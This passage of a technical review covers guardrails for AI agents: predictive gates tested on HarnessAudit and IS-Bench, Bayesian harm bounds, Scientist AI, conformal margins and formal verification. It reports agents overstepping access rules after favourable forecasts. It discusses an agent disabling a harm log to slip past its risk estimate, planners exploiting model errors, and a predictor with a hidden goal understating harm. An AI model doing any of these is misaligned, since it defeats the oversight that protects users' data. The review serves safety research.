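With this guard, an average of 7.2% of test runs across three benchmarks ended unsafely. The average rose to 12.3% when the guard judged actions without the summary, and to 14.9% for a version that had never learned to write summaries. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 68% of harmless tasks with the full guard, compared with 56% and 53% for these two variants. Simply blocking more actions would be expected to lower task completion, so the full guard's better results on both measures suggest that the predictions themselves helped. When the model received a summary of what actually followed, 5.2% of runs ended unsafely, but those summaries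 describe how the risk unfolds and may reveal the answer.

The training also shows why predictions must be accurate as well as support the right judgement. When Xiong and colleagues rewarded predictions only for supporting the right judgement, 12.9% of runs ended unsafely and the agent completed 39% of the harmless tasks. But all the training runs were simulated, and GPT-5.5 wrote both the safety labels and the summaries of what followed.

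SeerGuard, by Yu and colleagues, applies this approach to agents that operate mobile phones. According to Zhao and colleagues, it first screens the user's instruction, then predicts the phone's next state in words and assesses the risk of each action.

### Optional and enforced predictions

Tests of complete guards rarely separate the value of a prediction from the effect of blocking an action. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept the agent and tasks the same and compared no prediction, an optional prediction the agent had to request, and a prediction enforced by a gate. The same language model usually served as both agent and predictor. It predicted consequences as SafePred does, without a rollout.

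On HarnessAudit, the benchmark of digital office work, the safety adherence score starts at 100 and falls when the agent oversteps its limits on tools, files or information. Task completion is also a score out of 100. Each cell gives safety adherence first and task completion second:

| Agent | No prediction | Optional prediction | Enforced prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
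| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Enforcement raised safety adherence by 3 to 10 points for all four agents. GLM-5.3-Flash gained the most, but its task completion fell by more than 8 points. Qwen3.5-27B gained almost as much, and its completion fell by only about one point.

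Differences of two points or less in the table may be noise. Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-27B with predictions from two other models. They measured the agent's score without predictions separately for each of the three comparisons, and got 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8.

Enforcement raised Qwen3.5-27B's safety adherence by 8.3 points when the model made its own predictions, but by only 3.7 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash made them and 2.7 points when Gemini 3.7 Flash did. This experiment shows no benefit from using a separate predictor, even though one should be less likely to share the agent's mistakes.

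Optional predictions lowered Qwen3.5-27B's safety by 3 to 6 points with each of the three predictors. Judging from the recorded reasoning, agents seem to have treated a favourable forecast as permission. In one run, an agent had already drafted a compliance report and requested a prediction because filing the report was irreversible. The predicted risk was zero, so the agent filed it, and the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule. In another run, an agent published a prepared statement after a zero-risk forecast without checking further, though its earlier checks had been adequate and it broke no rule. On the file server, a wrong prediction that "backup_old" is a duplicate could do more harm than no prediction if it stops the agent from looking for another copy.

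Agents also requested a prediction in only 25% to 47% of runs on HarnessAudit and at most 16% of runs on IS-Bench, the benchmark of household tasks. After a prediction on HarnessAudit, they changed their next proposal about 90% of the time, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was only 0% to 20%.

Qian and colleagues had found similar problems outside safety in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026). According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, agents with access to a world model may rarely use it or may misinterpret its predictions, and forcing them to run simulations doesn't bring consistent gains. Access to predictions is therefore not enough to satisfy the premise that they govern what the agent does.

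Agents gain little, perhaps partly because they can already foresee many consequences. Without any external prediction, an agent told to clean an electric fan switched it off first to avoid a shock. Predictions from the same language model that runs the agent may therefore add little.

### Mixed results in the household

On IS-Bench, an agent can finish a task and still fail on safety, so the most useful figure is the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe.

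| Agent | Successful and confirmed safe, no prediction | Successful and confirmed safe, enforced prediction | Task success, no prediction | Task success, enforced prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0% | 22.4% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.4% | 33.0% | 96.2% | 92.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3% | 21.2% | 98.7% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.5% | 26.0% | 97.5% | 94.0% |

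Only Gemini 3.7 Flash clearly improved. GLM-5.3-Flash got worse, although it had the largest safety gain on the office tasks. Some runs had no clear safety verdict. Excluding those runs, GPT-5.6 Terra improved slightly, from 29.4% to 31.6%, so the direction of the small changes depends on how researchers count unclear cases.

The optional setting gives an idea of how large the noise is. GPT-5.6 Terra never used the prediction tool on IS-Bench in that setting, yet its share of successful and confirmed safe runs was 22.0%, compared with 27.5% without predictions. Because the agent received no forecasts, the 5.5-point difference must come from chance or from changes to its prompt when the tool was available. The difference is larger than the effect of enforcement on two of the four agents.

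Enforcement also required many more tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). On HarnessAudit, the average rose from about 135,000 per task to 850,000, or 6.3 times as many. On IS-Bench, it roughly tripled. In its developers' own test on OS-Harm, SafePred less than doubled token use but tripled the time per task. Much of the extra text comes from resending the history and policies to the predictor for every check, and from the agent's revisions after each block.

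### Blocking without foresight

To find out whether the content of the predictions mattered, Zhao and colleagues kept the gate and altered its feedback. In one version, unrelated text replaced the explanation. In another, they reversed the prediction, so that the gate blocked actions with a low predicted risk and allowed those with a high one. They also replaced predictions with real results by running each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, and checking the outcome against the safety rules. For Qwen3.5-27B on HarnessAudit, the scores were:

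| Feedback | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text in place of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

With the reversed predictions, the agent could hardly act, so it completed almost no work and broke few rules, which gave it the highest safety score. The same happened with GLM-5.3-Flash, which scored 87.4 for safety and 19.8 for completion, and with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored 100 and 4.7.

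Reversing a predictor's outputs can catch more dangers than the original predictions. The hypothetical predictor from earlier flagged 8 of 20 dangerous transitions and 10 of 980 safe ones. Reversed, it blocks the 12 dangerous transitions it missed, along with 970 safe ones. Its risk recall rises from 40% to 60%, but the agent can take only 18 of the 1,000 transitions.

In the test with unrelated text, Zhao and colleagues removed only the explanation, the risk score and the advice. They kept the model's original judgement of whether the action was risky, and a gate can still use that judgement to stop the right actions, even if the agent gets no useful explanation. Zhao and colleagues take the result as evidence that safety gains can survive corrupted predictions. However, it shows that Qwen3.5-27B didn't need the explanation to stay within its limits, not that the prediction was worthless.

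Without the explanation, Qwen3.5-27B completed much less of its work. This fits SafePred's results, where withholding the advice reduced the number of completed tasks but not compliance. If the gate blocks the deletion of "backup_old" and returns the reason, that no other copy exists, the agent can copy the folder to the archive server before deleting it, instead of having to guess what to try next.

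For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the explanation seems to have mattered for safety too. Removing it, damaging its key words or replacing it with unrelated text lowered both safety and completion compared with normal predictions. Gemini 3.7 Flash was also the only one of the three agents to benefit from the sandbox. Its safety score rose from 72.2 with predictions to 82.4 with sandbox results, and its completion score rose from 88.2 to 89.7. This suggests better information about consequences can make some agents both safer and more useful.

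Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash were no safer with real results than with predictions, and all three agents still committed violations. Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent may check one action and then ignore the finding in later decisions. The sandbox also covers only the tested action and the safety checks available for it, so an agent can still break a rule those checks miss.

A fair test of a predictive gate would compare it with one that blocks the same share of actions at random. If both gates block 10% of proposed actions, the random gate also stops about 10% of the harmful ones, so only the harm that the predictive gate prevents beyond this is due to how it selects actions. Neither SafePred's tests nor the experiments by Zhao and colleagues included a random gate. Another useful test would compare a model that predicts consequences with one that judges the same actions directly,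 using the same policies, gate and advice.

On the file server, the predictive gate also has to outperform a simple rule that blocks every deletion. That rule would protect the accounts with no forecast and almost no computing time, and the agent could still move the old logs to the archive server. Prediction becomes worthwhile when the rule blocks too much, for example when the agent needs to clear the installation cache or the archive server is full. The manager should therefore compare how often the gate and the rule let the agent destroy something that nobody can restore when both free the same amount of disk space.

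## Bounding the probability of harm when the model is uncertain

The gates in the previous section compare a predicted risk with a threshold. Suppose the world model estimates a 3% chance that deleting "backup_old" destroys the accounts, and the manager's limit is 5%. The gate allows the deletion whether the estimate is based on records from thousands of similar servers or is little better than a guess. If the true probability is 20%, the gate cannot detect the error.

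A bound on the probability of harm is a number that the true probability does not exceed, provided certain conditions hold. The true probability is the one that a correct theory of the server would give, based on the same observations. A valid bound can be far above the true probability, so a planner that enforces a limit using the bound will reject some harmless actions. In return, the limit applies to the real server and not only to the agent's model of it.

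### Three theories about one folder

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive such bounds by keeping many theories in play at once. A theory is a possible world model that gives a probability for every observation. Each theory $\tau$ starts with a prior probability $P(\tau)$. After the agent has seen data $D$, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that the theory gave to those data, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

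$$P(\tau \mid D) \;\propto\; P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)$$

The result is the theory's posterior probability. The variable $H$ is 1 if harm happens and 0 otherwise. Each theory also gives a probability of harm for $x$, which stands for an action and the situation in which it is taken.

In an invented example, a program is supposed to copy every folder on the file server to the archive each night. The agent considers three theories about how well the program works. Deleting a folder that has no copy counts as harm, and "backup_old" is as likely as any other folder to lack one.

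| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the program works and misses one folder in 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B: the program silently skips one folder in five | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| C: the program broke long ago and nine folders in ten have no copy | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The products add up to about 2.8%, the average forecast, which passes the 5% limit. Bengio and colleagues instead look for the cautious theory, the one with the largest product:

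$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_\tau \; P(\tau \mid D)\,P(H=1 \mid x,\tau,D)$$

The chosen theory is B, so the guardrail uses B's forecast of 20%, without scaling it down by B's low posterior, and rejects the deletion. Theory C predicts more harm but is too implausible to be chosen. Using the highest forecast of any theory would be even safer, but for almost every useful action, some far-fetched theory predicts disaster.

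With the data so far, however, 20% is not a guaranteed bound. If theory C is true, the real probability of harm is 90%.

### Enough independent data

The first theorem covers observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution, such as checks on folders picked at random. It assumes a finite or countable list of theories that includes the true one, $\tau^*$, with a prior above zero. No two theories may make identical predictions about the observations. Then, with probability 1, there is some number of observations $N$ after which

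$$P(H=1 \mid x,\tau^*,D) \;\le\; P(H=1 \mid x,\tilde\tau,D)$$

With enough data, the true theory has a higher posterior than any other, so the cautious theory's posterior is no higher than the true theory's. The cautious theory has the largest product of posterior and harm probability, so its product is at least as large as the true theory's. Its harm probability must therefore be at least as high as the true theory's.

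In the example, the agent could check random folders for archive copies. If the first 14 all have one, theory A becomes the cautious theory, the estimate falls to 0.1%, and the agent may delete "backup_old". If the first folder has no copy, theory C becomes the cautious theory and the estimate rises to 90%.

The theorem does not give the value of $N$, and the agent cannot tell when it has reached $N$. How fast evidence builds up depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. If theory A is true, the odds of A over B take about 14 checks on average to grow twentyfold. If theory B predicted that the program skips only one folder in 100, the same growth would take about 445 checks. Safety constraints are often about rare events, and theories whose predictions differ only on rare events take many checks to tell apart.

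### When each observation depends on the last

An agent chooses what to look at next based on what it has already seen, and its actions change the server. Its observations are therefore not independent, and the posterior probability of the true theory is not guaranteed to approach 1.

The second theorem relies on a weaker fact. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. This is because the reciprocal of that posterior never rises on average when the true theory generates the data. Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal to a share price from which nobody can expect to profit. If such a price had more than a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold, an investor could make money on average by buying the share and selling it if it reached ten times the purchase price.

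The guardrail therefore keeps a set of plausible theories, $S_\alpha$, and uses the highest harm forecast in the set. To build the set, it ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory stays in if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at all times $t$ and for all actions,

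$$P(H_t=1 \mid x_t,\tau^*,D_t) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in S_\alpha} P(H_t=1 \mid x_t,\tau,D_t)$$

The bound holds from the start, however the observations depend on each other and even if theories overlap. But $\alpha$ has to be very small. If each of the three theories started with a prior of at least 10% and the manager wants 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.005. Theory C, with a posterior of 1%, stays in the set, and the bound is 90%. One check that finds a copy removes C, and 14 such checks in a row also remove B.

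The priors shrink as the list of theories grows. If the true theory's prior is one in a million, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00000005, so a theory can still block an action even after the data have made it extremely implausible. The paper also gives a simpler bound, the largest product divided by $\delta P(\tau^*)$, which doesn't require building the set. In the example this bound is 0.018/0.005, or 360%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

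Both theorems hold for every action at once, so the bounds still apply if a planner compares a thousand deletions and picks the one that looks safest. This is useful in planning because a search for the best-looking plan tends to select plans that the model wrongly rates highly. However, the bounds require the exact posterior.

### A slot machine that can explode

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent can see each arm's ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward, and an arm's reward is the number of those features it has, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists counts as a theory. The agent starts by giving every theory equal probability and updates the probabilities after every pull.

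If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the typical expected reward of the best arm, so the arms with the highest expected rewards are also the most dangerous. This is meant to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes.

All the guardrails reject an arm if its estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit, but they estimate that chance differently. One uses the true theory, which no real agent would know. At a limit of 10% per pull, even this guardrail allowed many explosions, because a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93% chance of at least one. The manager's limit of 5% would allow a 72% chance over 25 actions, so the limit on each action has to be much stricter than the risk the manager will accept for the whole job.

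A guardrail that used the average forecast had no explosions at strict limits and frequent ones at loose limits. The results for the set of plausible theories depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were common. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it rejected nearly everything, so the agent was safe but earned little reward. In between, it performed much like the average, sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward and sometimes the reverse. The single cautious theory was about as restrictive as the set with a low $\alpha$. The theorem behind it assumes independent data, and the agent's choices violated that assumption.

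The experiment therefore shows no clear advantage over the average forecast. The settings with a guarantee were also very restrictive. Each theory's prior is 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and any $\alpha$ above about 0.001 has no guarantee.

In a separate test, the agent pulled arms at random with no guardrail. At larger values of $\alpha$, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when $\alpha$ was large, so the high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms.

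### What the bounds take for granted

In the slot machine example, the agent's list of theories always included the true one. On the file server, theories A, B and C all leave out the possibility that somebody deletes archive copies to save space. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong when the true theory is missing, using a fair coin and an agent that considers only two theories, for example that heads comes up 70% of the time or 30%. The posterior never settles, and swings between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. If one theory predicted harm and the other didn't, the agent would at times be almost sure that a dangerous action was safe.

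Calculating the posterior also takes a lot of compute. A program can go through 1,024 theories one by one, but nobody can list every theory about an office. The proposed solution is to train a neural network to estimate the posterior directly, though Bengio and colleagues expect the set of plausible theories to be much harder to approximate than the posterior itself. An approximation also brings back the problem of model exploitation. The proofs do not cover a network's errors, and the paper lists as an open problem how to make sure the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

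The theorems need data that carry information about harm, though they don't require a written definition of it. The paper leaves the source of those data to future work. If two theories agree on every observation and disagree only on whether losing an old draft counts as harm, no amount of data will show which is right. The set-based bound keeps both theories, so the agent may never be allowed to delete a draft.

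In a more worrying version of this problem, the agent could tamper with the record of harm. Suppose the agent learns about harm from a log of lost files. Under one theory, $H=1$ means that a loss has occurred, and under another, it means that the log has recorded a loss. While the log works, the two theories make the same predictions, so the data favour neither. If the agent disables the log and then destroys a folder, the missing entry counts as evidence for the second theory, under which unrecorded losses are harmless.

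With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories very probably stay in the set as long as the log has never failed. If the first theory also counts disabling the log as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a failure that nobody notices, the correct theory starts to lose weight.

Finally, a language model's forecast is at best an average over theories, not a posterior over them. A forecast of a 3% chance of harm could mean that every theory predicts 3%, or that one theory with a posterior probability of 3.3% predicts 90% while the rest predict 0%. The two cases have nearly the same average but call for very different levels of caution.

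Asking the model a hundred times doesn't reveal the theories behind the number either. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the probabilities inside a language model describe how a text is likely to continue, not how likely a claim is to be true. Asking the model to list several theories and give each a weight may well produce better warnings than a single number, but the weights would also be predicted text, so the theorems wouldn't apply to them.

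### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model would generate causal theories to explain the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high.

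The theories would be statements in ordinary or formal language, so nobody would have to list them in advance. This makes it more likely, but not certain, that a good theory is among them. Because the posterior takes a lot of computation, the researchers would train a neural network to approximate it, using an objective that only the correct probabilities fully satisfy. More computing power should then bring the network's answers closer to those probabilities. As a short-term step, they suggested fine-tuning an existing language model to generate explanatory hypotheses, though this would give weaker assurances.

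In July 2026, LawZero, a Montreal non-profit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, published a formal safety case for the design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes how to prepare the training data so that the system separates facts from claims. A direct measurement of free disk space would count as a fact. An email saying that every folder has a backup would become the statement that an administrator wrote this on a certain date, and the system would still have to estimate whether the backups exist. The paper sets out what this preparation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

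The guardrail in the safety case compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds it. It withholds the answer if

$$\operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{withhold}) \;\ge\; \theta, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold set by the designers. Applied to the folder, the average forecast is 2.8% for deleting it. If the risk of leaving it alone is 0.1%, the difference is about 3.4, which means that deletion multiplies the odds of harm by nearly 29.

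This rule uses the average over theories, whereas the 2024 bounds used cautious theories, so their guarantee doesn't apply to it. The threshold must be low for the rule to be cautious. The rule also assumes that withholding is safe, but Bengio and colleagues note that a guardrail for actions needs a safe default instead.

The main theorem in the safety case addresses another danger, which is that training might produce a predictor that behaves as if it had a hidden goal and understates harm to achieve it. It gives the bound

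$$\Pr[\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}] \;\le\; C \times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper acknowledges that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

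The argument that $R$ is tiny depends on severe harm requiring many errors. In the paper's example, a predictor screens replies from a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm occurs only if it misses 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the share would be far larger if the errors had a common cause.

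One wrong prediction is enough to lose the accounts. The safety case does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and it measures safety against the posterior instead of the truth. If the data contain no sign that the nightly copies are failing, an honest predictor will miss the danger and the theorem will still hold. The theorem therefore offers little reassurance about the file server, although a predictor with no hidden goal would protect it better than one whose goals favored misleading predictions.

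LawZero has reported little testing so far. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case, says the case rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to check them. The experiments on LawZero's research page test whether language models can detect disturbances to their internal activations, and none tests a guardrail against harm. LawZero (2026) announced in late July that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI. The immediate goal, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, is a guardrail that attaches to existing models.

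### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a predictor's past errors to set a safety margin for its next prediction. It gives a guarantee without requiring any theories or priors.

Suppose the manager has records of 99 deletions, each with the cost that the model predicted and the cost that followed. The error $s_i$ is the actual cost minus the predicted one, so a positive error means that the model underestimated the harm. Sort the $n$ errors from smallest to largest and, for an accepted failure rate $\varepsilon$, take

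$$\hat q = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil\text{-th smallest of } s_1,\dots,s_n$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and $n = 99$, this is the 95th smallest error. If it is 1.6, the manager adds 1.6 to the next predicted cost, and

$$\Pr[\text{actual cost} \le \text{predicted cost} + \hat q\,] \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon$$

This works because the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 errors, so it has at most a 5% chance of being among the five largest. It works however inaccurate the model is, because a worse model gets a wider margin. It requires only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that the new deletion could equally well have been any of the recorded ones.

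*SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025) applies the method to driving plans. One language model proposes several paths for a car, and a second picks the best from a lettered list. A path's score is 1 minus the probability that the second model gives to its letter. The researchers calculate $\hat q$ from recorded drives, which they assume to be safe. In a new situation, they keep every path with a score of at most $\hat q$. If the remaining paths are similar, the car takes the one with the lowest estimated collision risk, and if they differ too much, a human takes over. The researchers report up to 70% fewer collisions than with other planning methods, even without human help.

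The paper proves that the remaining set contains a safe path with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, then claims the same probability that the path the car takes is safe. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a set with one safe path can also contain unsafe ones. It holds only if similar paths are equally safe or the collision estimate leads to a safe choice, but two nearly identical paths can differ in whether they hit a cyclist. Even the first claim holds only if the first model proposed a safe path.

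*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) uses a stricter rule for robots that follow spoken-style instructions. At each step, the language model gives every available action a confidence score, and the actions that pass a threshold form a set. The robot acts on its own only if the set contains exactly one action, and otherwise asks a person. If the set includes the correct action, a robot acting on its own must be choosing correctly. To cover a whole plan, the method scores each calibration task by the model's lowest confidence in the correct action at any step. Such robots ask for help very often when the required confidence level is high, so *CoFineLLM* trains the language model to produce smaller sets.

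### When the planner chooses the case

The 95% guarantee requires the deletion to be drawn the same way as the 99 in the records. A planner breaks this requirement when it picks a deletion because its predicted cost is low.

Suppose it compares 20 plans with the same true cost and independent prediction errors, and each plan on its own has a 95% chance of staying within the margin. The plan with the lowest predicted cost is the one whose cost the model underestimates most. It stays within the margin only if all 20 do, and the chance of that is

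$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

Like overall accuracy, the guarantee can hide rare dangers. If 2% of deletions destroy data, a model that underestimates the harm from all of them can still satisfy a 95% guarantee. A planner that maximizes freed space might choose these deletions much more often than the people in the records did.

One remedy is to widen the margin until it covers all the candidates at once. If each of 20 plans has at most a 0.25% chance of exceeding its margin, the chance that any of them does is at most 5%, even if their errors are related. Setting this margin takes at least 399 recorded cases, compared with 19 for a single plan and 19,999 for 1,000 plans.

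The manager could instead calibrate on the plans that the planner picks on a few hundred test copies of servers. A plan that it picks on a new server of the same kind then resembles the recorded ones, so the 95% applies again until the planner searches harder, the model changes or the agent moves to a different kind of server. Damage that nobody has noticed yet would still enter the records as zero damage and could make the margin too small.

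## Having language models write formal models that software can check

A language model can write the rules of an environment in a formal language. A person can then read the rules and correct any errors before the agent acts, whereas a safety margin can allow for a world model's errors but doesn't help anyone find them. Ordinary software uses the rules to find or check plans, so the language model doesn't have to predict what each action will do.

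The formal model can take several forms. A planning-language description lists what must be true before each action and what the action changes. A program takes a state and an action and computes the next state. A stochastic game adds probabilities and several players, such as the agent, the manager and the accountant, who make their own choices and may see different things.

### Rules for a planner

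The standard planning language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. On the file server, a rule for deleting a folder might look like this:

```
(:action delete-folder
  :parameters (?f - folder)
  :precondition (and (on-server ?f) (on-archive ?f))
  :effect (not (on-server ?f)))
```

The agent may delete folder `?f` only if the folder is on both the file server and the archive server. After the deletion, the folder is no longer on the file server. Given such rules, a list of starting facts and a goal, a planning program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

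In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write PDDL rules for 41 actions, most of them for a household robot. Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors. Only three were syntax errors, and the rest were factual, such as missing preconditions. For example, the rule for picking up an object lacked the condition that nothing be stacked on top of it. GPT-4 fixed all the errors after people pointed them out in plain English.

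With the corrected rules, a conventional planner found valid plans for 95% of the household tasks and all of the delivery tasks. GPT-4 found valid plans for 15% and 0% when it planned on its own, and for 48% and 33% when software checked its plans against the rules and reported the errors. Current language models plan much better than GPT-4 did in May 2023, so the gap may well be smaller now. The planner depended on people to correct the rules and supply the true starting facts.

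The conventional planner sometimes did odd things that GPT-4 rarely did, such as putting a knife on a toaster, because nothing in the rules discouraged them. This kind of planner accepts any action the rules permit, so a common-sense norm affects the plan only if the language model includes it in the rules.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general framework for getting safety guarantees from formal models. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks whether the AI, or a particular output, satisfies the specification according to the world model. It produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that other people can audit.

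People don't need to understand how the AI that proposes a plan works, because the verifier has to approve the plan before it is carried out. They don't need to follow the proof either, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof, even one that was very hard to find.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked. For world models, a trained black-box simulator is at level 1 of 5, and a language model that predicts the next state in free text would presumably belong there too. Probabilistic programs written by language models could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. For specifications, rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets are at level 2 of 7. SafePred's written policies fit this description.

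On the file server, the language model could write rules for copying and deleting folders. The manager's specification could be that every folder containing company records must always exist in at least one place. With $R$ for the set of these folders and $\lor$ for "or", the specification is

$$\text{for every step } t \text{ and every } f \in R:\quad \text{OnServer}_t(f) \,\lor\, \text{OnArchive}_t(f)$$

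The verifier can prove this in a few lines. At the start, every folder in $R$ is on the file server. Copying a folder to the archive server removes nothing. Deleting a folder removes it from the file server, but the precondition requires a copy on the archive server. If the specification holds before an action, it therefore holds afterwards, including after any number of actions in any order.

This is a stronger result than a good score on test cases because it covers every plan the rules allow. A planner could compare a million plans, and none would violate the specification within the model. The planner chooses to copy "backup_old" to the archive server and delete the original, which frees 180 gigabytes.

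### A valid proof and a lost folder

Suppose the archive server erases any folder with "backup" in its name after 90 days. The language model had no information about this and wrote no rule for it. Three months after the clean-up, last year's accounts are gone. The proof contains no mistake, but it applies to a server that never erases archived files, unlike the company's.

The starting facts can also be wrong. The archive server might list a folder called "backup_old" that is only a shortcut to the original. If the language model records the shortcut as a copy, the rules allow the agent to delete the original immediately. The verifier can't detect either problem because it checks the plan against the formal model, not the server. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore define the guarantee as holding only relative to the world model.

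Once somebody adds the erasure rule, the same verifier quickly finds that copying the folder, deleting the original, and waiting 90 days loses the accounts. It rejects the plan, and the planner can move the old logs instead. An administrator who read the original rules might also have noticed that none of them ever removes a folder from the archive server. The main advantage of a written model is that people can read its assumptions and object to them, which they can't do with a forecast of a 3% chance of harm.

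Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest how to account for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that provably satisfies the specification for $n$ steps should satisfy it in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and 20 steps, this is about 82%. The proof doesn't give a value for $\varepsilon$, so someone has to estimate it. An estimate based on typical actions could be too low because of model exploitation.

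Another approach is to make the model conservative, so that it includes everything that could happen and perhaps some things that could not. Because people are hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list possible human behaviours without giving them probabilities. The verifier must then show that the plan is safe for each one.

On the file server, the model could allow any archive copy to disappear at any time. This covers the erasure rule even if nobody knows about it, but it also makes the verifier reject every deletion of a company record, however many archive copies there are. A less pessimistic model could allow at most one copy to disappear before somebody notices. The agent could then delete an original if two other copies remained. But a single erasure rule might apply to both copies, and then the model would be wrong and the accounts would be lost again.

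Because the assumptions can fail, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trustworthy backup system when events contradict the model. Monitoring would do little to protect the accounts, though, because the original would have been gone for three months by the time the archive copy disappeared.

### Models that run but differ from the situation

Whether this approach works depends on how well language models turn a description into a formal model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 44 scenarios to test this. Ten are toy environments for checking the scoring method, nine are simple games with known rules, 11 are open-ended situations with several stakeholders, and 14 depend on cultural norms. Five language models wrote stochastic games for the scenarios,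 and the researchers analysed 410 first attempts.

Each game also had a reference model written by hand. With reasoning switched off, each language model tried three times to model each of the nine games, for a total of 135 attempts. Of these, 134 were mechanically valid, meaning that they ran, their probabilities added up to 1, and their states and actions were consistent with each other. Only 28 of those matched the reference exactly.

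To score the others, the researchers first paired up the players, states and actions in the two models, so that different names wouldn't count as errors. They then compared what could happen in the first three steps. If $M(X,Y)$ measures how much structure two models share, $G$ is the generated model and $R$ is the reference, the score combines

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{M(G,R)}{M(R,R)}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{M(G,R)}{M(G,G)}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times \text{precision}}{\text{coverage} + \text{precision}}$$

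Coverage is the share of the reference that the generated model reproduces, and precision is the share of the generated model that the reference supports. For example, a model that reproduces the whole reference but is three times as large has a coverage of 1, a precision of 1/3 and an $F_1$ of 0.5.

The mean $F_1$ of the valid models was 0.366. The results for each language model, over all 27 of its attempts, were:

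| Language model | Coverage | Precision | Mean F1 | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 |
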